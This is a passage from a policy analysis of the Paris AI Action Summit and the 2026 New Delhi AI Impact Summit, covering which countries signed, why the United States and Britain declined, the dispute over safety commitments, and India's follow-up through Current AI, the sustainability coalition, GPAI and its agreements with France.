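All 27 EU members are among those 58, so nearly half of the named countries belong to one bloc. Seven are African: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. India is the only one from South Asia, which is awkward for a co-chair that presents itself as the voice of the Global South. The group is still wider than at earlier summits. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts 29 signatories at Bletchley and 11 at Seoul. The Seoul figure is for the leaders' declaration. 27 countries and the EU supported a separate statement by ministers there.

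China signed in Paris, "to the surprise of some observers" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). It had signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul. India and France thus secured the signature of only one of the two leading AI powers, since the United States declined to sign.

Other governments may also have chosen not to sign. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that "multiple other countries" from the Bletchley process refused. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had all signed at Bletchley but are missing from the list of 58 signatories. Their absence is weaker evidence than a declared refusal, though, and only the British and American decisions attracted much attention.

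### Why Britain refused

A British government spokesperson said that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The quotation comes from a Financial Times report that Unique Tokens republished as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. The report also quotes a person close to the government who called the wording "too restrictive". These two complaints are hard to reconcile, since a vague text without obligations can't restrict anyone much. BusinessCloud quotes a third explanation, that the text did not reflect British policy "on opportunity and security".

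The complaint about security fits the text, which does not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or other deliberate misuse of advanced models, all of which had concerned Britain at Bletchley. The footnote on civil uses cannot fully explain Britain's refusal to sign, because Britain had accepted the same limit before.

Some critics suspected that Britain was following the United States. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that it was unclear whether Britain objected to any particular passage or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump". Asked about this, the prime minister's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Britain joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity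 at the summit, so it evidently had no general objection to environmental language or to working with France. It may still have wanted to avoid differing from Washington on the main text.

### Why the United States refused

Washington gave no immediate reason. Vance's speech at the plenary was the nearest thing to an official explanation, and it was mainly about regulation. According to Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and made four points:

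- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard"
- "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off
- AI must stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool of censorship
- the administration would pursue AI growth that benefits workers

Vance's examples of bad regulation were European. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act for its rules on removing content. He also criticised the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, for the compliance costs it puts on small firms. He warned governments against partnerships with "authoritarian" suppliers of cheap technology, an apparent reference to China.

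The speech explains the administration's dispute with the EU better than it explains the refusal to sign, because the statement creates no rules for companies and does not contain the word "regulation".

The Financial Times has the best-sourced account of why the United States did not sign. An official at the talks said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off, and the newspaper pointed to the statement's sixth priority, on international cooperation and coordination in governance. The official was anonymous and came from a country that had signed, so this is a second-hand account of American motives, but it comes from someone in the negotiations. It also fits the speeches, as Modi had called for "collective, global efforts" on governance and standards moments before Vance took the stage.

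The Independent's *UK and US said to have not signed leaders’ declaration* (2025) mentions American concerns about references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that Washington had demanded a text without references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If that is right, the drafters met one of the three conditions by leaving out existential risk. But it was already absent from the draft of 30 January, so it is hard to say whether they omitted it to please Washington or because the French organisers did not want it. Bouverot, Macron's envoy, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer.

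### The dispute over safety

Critics mainly objected that the statement ignored severe risks and required almost nothing of anyone. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes" and complained that it contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI systems. Andrea Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, called it a "wasted opportunity". CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, another group concerned with extreme risks, urged countries not to sign.

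A comparison with the earlier summits supports much of this. At Bletchley, governments had warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control". In Seoul, they had agreed to identify thresholds at which the risks from an advanced model would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains neither the thresholds nor a plan for developing them. France and India, the co-chairs in Paris, were passing over their own commitment, since both had joined the Seoul ministerial statement that contained it. The Australian Department of Industry's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) describes the Paris text as building on the earlier declarations. The text does praise Bletchley and Seoul, but it does not build on the agreement about thresholds.

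Companies had made a related promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that the summit programme excluded any follow-up. According to Caroli, many of the companies had complied, but none presented its framework at the main event. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes participants hastily organising sessions on security threats in hotels around Paris. France ran the programme from day to day, so the French organisers were more responsible for these choices than India was.

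People whose main concern was not extreme risk also objected. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told Computer Weekly that the text offered "no tools to ensure tech companies are held accountable for harms". That criticism applies equally to the subjects the organisers chose to emphasise.

Indian officials saw the change of emphasis as an improvement. Krishnan of MeitY called Paris a "re-balancing" and, according to PTI, considered its outcomes very positive for every country, rich or poor. An analysis published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, also described the summit as a success and praised the move from speculative long-term dangers to jobs, market concentration and the needs of developing countries. Tasioulas and colleagues, who work on AI ethics at Oxford, also welcomed the shift away from existential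 threats.

Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, defended the summit, telling Computer Weekly that institutions and money matter "far more" than a communiqué. He pointed to the public-interest foundation and the sustainability coalition. This is a reasonable way to judge a summit, but it implies that the statement had limited importance.

The defenders are right that the statement broadened the discussion. A government with few chips and no leading AI company has more reason to care about access and jobs than about testing models it cannot build. About twice as many governments signed in Paris as at Bletchley. But the defenders do not show that broadening the discussion required saying less about safety. The statement could have continued the work on thresholds in one sentence without taking anything away from developing countries. Even eTrade for all called the text's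 recognition of safety "very weak", because in diplomatic language to "note" a commitment falls well short of endorsing it.

The favoured subjects also received little more than attention. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the public-interest platform "promising", but wanted stronger international action on systemic risks. The eTrade for all analysis emphasises the words "countries must have ownership of their transition strategies", but they appear in a reference to the Paris Pact and are not binding.

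The critics do not show that a tougher text would have attracted more support. A serious passage on security might have won over Britain, which complained that the statement avoided the subject, but it would hardly have won over Vance, who began by telling the other leaders that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

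## What India committed to in Paris and what followed

Modi closed the leaders' session on 11 February 2025 with an address of about a hundred words. According to *PM Modi’s Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit* (narendramodi.in, 2025), he welcomed two new bodies, Current AI and the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which he called the "AI Foundation" and the "Council for Sustainable AI", and promised them "our full support". He also asked for the intergovernmental partnership GPAI to become "truly global", with more room for the Global South, and said India "would be happy to host the next Summit". He said the day's discussions showed "unity in vision and unity in purpose", although the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement.

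Hosting was the only one of these promises that India could carry out mostly by itself. Modi named no budget, deadline or ministry for the others, so readers can judge "full support" only by what the new bodies did and what India contributed to them.

### Current AI

Current AI is a non-profit that funds data sets, open-source tools and methods for auditing AI systems. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, describes its aim as a free public alternative to privately owned models. Current AI started with $400 million. Its *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists the core partners as the French government, Google, Salesforce and four philanthropic organisations. Stanciuc's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (2026) puts France's contribution at €100 million, about a quarter of the total.

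Sources disagree on whether India was one of the founding governments. The Paris statement names nine founders: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The launch release also lists nine "country partners", but with Switzerland instead of India. A second version of the release from Current AI raises the number of supporting governments from eight to ten, and Desmarais counts eleven in *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit*. Ten is probably right, because Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted* names ten countries that adopted a charter on public-interest AI the same day, and combining the two lists of nine gives the same ten countries. India may have joined too late for the first version of the release.

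Macron told the New Delhi summit a year later that France and India had "jointly launched Current AI", according to the rough transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). This gives India generous credit, since Modi himself had congratulated France on the initiative and neither version of the release names India as a funder.

Current AI's funding has grown very little. The partnership set out to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*. In July 2026, seventeen months after the launch, Stanciuc put total commitments at just over $400 million, about 16% of the target. Current AI had only just begun to spend.

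India's most concrete contribution came through Bhashini, the government's language translation programme. Bhashini and Current AI built a small open-source device and showed a prototype at the New Delhi summit. According to Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI*, it runs several AI models offline and supports more than 22 languages, so people can ask questions in their own language without an internet connection. Bhashini also collects language data from native speakers, which is valuable because it is scarce. Abhishek Singh, who led the governance working group for India in Paris, pointed out in Swissnex's *Looking Forward to Advancing New Delhi Summit Commitments with Switzerland* that English Wikipedia has more than 7 million articles and Hindi Wikipedia at most 200,000. The prototype is a modest result so far, but it fits the purpose the founders gave Current AI.

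In July 2026 Current AI also published a catalogue of open-source AI called the Gap Map. According to Willison's *Open Source AI Gap Map* (2026), the first version describes 421 products from 228 organisations, including 85 models and 50 data sets, and leaves about 24,400 other items unsorted. The catalogue could help funders see what is missing.

### The Coalition for Sustainable AI

France set up the coalition with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. India joined it, according to the Indian government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser.

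Macron said in February 2026 that the coalition had more than 200 supporters, and announced that France, India and UNESCO were launching an international challenge for sustainable AI models. Governments at the New Delhi summit also discussed voluntary principles for "resilient, innovative and efficient AI", which Singh said focus partly on reducing energy use.

The number of supporters shows interest in the coalition, but its effect on electricity use or emissions is unknown. That effect would be hard to isolate because AI companies already have a financial reason to make their models cheaper to run.

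### GPAI

Modi asked for GPAI to be more inclusive, which India had already pressed for at the ministers' informal meeting in Paris. India could propose new members but couldn't admit them alone.

GPAI had 29 members when Canada and France issued their joint declaration in September 2024. According to the Government of Canada, the two governments backed a new "integrated partnership" of GPAI and OECD members and welcomed new members from emerging and developing economies. The merger brought the number of countries to 44 before the Paris summit, but most of the countries it added were European, so it did little about the imbalance that Modi complained of.

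It is unclear how many developing countries have joined GPAI since Paris, if any, so India's call can't be counted as a success on present evidence. The New Delhi summit was open to far more governments than GPAI is, and it probably did more to bring developing countries into discussions about AI.

### The agreements with France

India and France issued a separate Declaration on Artificial Intelligence on 12 February 2025, the day after the summit. The two governments said they would "seek to ensure" that AI norms and standards "reflect democratic values", as ETV Bharat's *India, France Seek To Ensure Standards Governing AI Use Reflect Democratic Values* (2025) reports. They wanted a framework for public-interest AI that respects human rights, intellectual property and privacy. They also called for international cooperation to build AI skills and capacity.

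The declaration goes further on human rights than Modi's opening speech. But it sets out principles, and "seek to ensure" is weak wording for a commitment. In their joint statement on Modi's visit (PMIndia, 2025), the two leaders say they launched an AI "Roadmap", which seems to be the same document under a more ambitious name.

France agreed to host ten Indian start-ups at Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris, to help them enter European markets. This went ahead in 2025, when the IndiaAI Mission ran a scheme for ten AI start-ups with Station F and the business school HEC Paris. It is unclear how much business those companies then won in Europe.

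India's Department of Science and Technology and INRIA, the French research institute for computer science, signed a letter of intent to establish an Indo-French centre for the digital sciences. Such letters usually don't bind anyone to a budget or an opening date. It is unclear whether the centre has opened.

India and France launched another joint institute, for AI in health. In New Delhi, Macron described it as a partnership between the Sorbonne, the Paris Brain Institute and AIIMS, a leading public hospital and medical school in Delhi. It was not one of the AI agreements announced in Paris, but the joint statement of February 2025 had named digital health as a priority for cooperation.

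### From Paris to New Delhi

The French presidency confirmed India as the next host within hours of Modi's offer, according to NDTV's *India To Host Next AI Summit* (2025). India first said it would hold the summit later in 2025. Singh told Swissnex that preparations began in July, which left little time to organise a global summit that year. The India AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026. It was due to end on 20 February, according to PIB, the Indian government's press office, but Singh says it ran until the 21st.

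It was much larger than the Paris meeting. Singh counted more than 500,000 participants and over 500 sessions. He also said India had held about 600 preparatory events, more than 100 of them abroad, so that other countries would feel some ownership of the agenda.

India organised the programme under three principles, "People, Planet and Progress", the first two of which already appear in the title of the Paris statement. The seven themes listed in *MeitY unveils the logo and key flagship initiatives* can be matched roughly with those of Paris:

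| Paris theme | Closest New Delhi themes |
| --- | --- |
| Public interest AI | Democratising AI Resources; Social Good |
| Future of work | Human Capital |
| Innovation and culture | Science; Inclusion |
| Trust in AI | Safe and Trusted AI |
| Global governance | None |
| Energy and the environment (discussed across themes) | Resilience |

The lack of a governance theme is surprising because Singh had jointly led the governance group for Paris and was now one of the main organisers. Governance did come up elsewhere. Nachiappan (2026), in *India’s AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit*, describes discussions of testing, common standards and the exchange of evidence, which treated safety as part of development. These subjects are useful, but narrower than the shared international framework that the French had asked for before Paris.

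Because his ministry ran the New Delhi event, Vaishnaw had a more visible role there than in Paris. Part of his message concerned chips. Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026) links him to the government's plans for training semiconductor engineers. Those plans fit the emphasis on skills in Paris, though chip manufacturing serves India's industrial policy at least as much as any commitment from that summit.

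In his speech, Macron looked back on the year since Paris. He said AI had become "a major field of strategic competition", and pointed to the American data-centre project Stargate and China's DeepSeek. He argued that India and Europe had both chosen independence, India with small models that can run on a phone and Europe with larger ones. He also admitted that "big tech got even bigger", although the Paris signatories had wanted to avoid market concentration.

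### Who signed the New Delhi declaration

The United States and Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Singh told Swissnex in March 2026 that 92 countries had endorsed it, and his list includes China, Russia, Australia and the EU. Nidhi Singh, who hosts the podcast *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* from the think tank Carnegie India, says only that the number is "over 80" (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026). Both figures are well above the 63 signatories in Paris.

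Abhishek Singh attributes the American signature to the long consultation. The consultation may have helped, but he was praising his own work, and two other explanations are at least as plausible.

One explanation is the text of the New Delhi declaration. Language on international governance had reportedly put the Americans off in Paris. The New Delhi declaration follows the summit's seven themes, so it has no separate heading for governance, and it relies on voluntary initiatives. Singh's examples of these include guiding principles on retraining workers, a "Trusted AI Commons" and an online platform with more than 80 examples of AI use from 30 countries. A government can endorse these without accepting that any international body should have a say over its companies. The American position had hardly changed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the US delegation, told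 the summit that the administration rejected global governance of AI.

The other explanation is India's relationship with the United States. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and critical minerals, and the two governments signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". It would have been awkward for the United States to refuse to sign India's declaration in the same week. France had no comparable agreement to offer the United States in Paris.

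Either way, India obtained two signatures that it and France had failed to get a year earlier. To get them, it seems to have accepted a declaration that gives less prominence to international governance, on which the Paris statement was already weak.

### What the Global South gained

The New Delhi summit was the first in the series to take place in a developing country, which changed what people talked about. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attended all four summits. He said on the podcast that Paris had turned towards economic opportunity and that India brought the perspective of countries still gaining access to technology. The episode notes describe conversations in New Delhi about crop yields, public services and jobs. Cuéllar did not think this change had to weaken work on safety, but said some risks, particularly loss of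 control over AI systems, still get too little attention.

Computing power is harder to share than influence over the agenda. A New Delhi working group proposed a common computing platform for the Global South, modelled on India's subsidised GPUs, which would directly address the shortage Modi had described in Paris. But Singh said the platform would need money and cooperation from institutions such as the UN, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, and he could only hope for a framework by the next summit, in Geneva. Other officials may have to negotiate the framework, since Swissnex already describes Singh in a headline as a former additional secretary at the ministry.

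India did better for itself. According to Nachiappan, companies and investors announced more than $250 billion in non-binding infrastructure pledges at the summit. Some benefits may reach other countries, for instance through a new project with Italy and Kenya to spread AI in Africa. Nachiappan warns that India still depends on foreign chips, cloud services and capital, and that partnerships like Pax Silica could deepen this dependence. Most other developing countries are also dependent and have smaller markets to bargain with.
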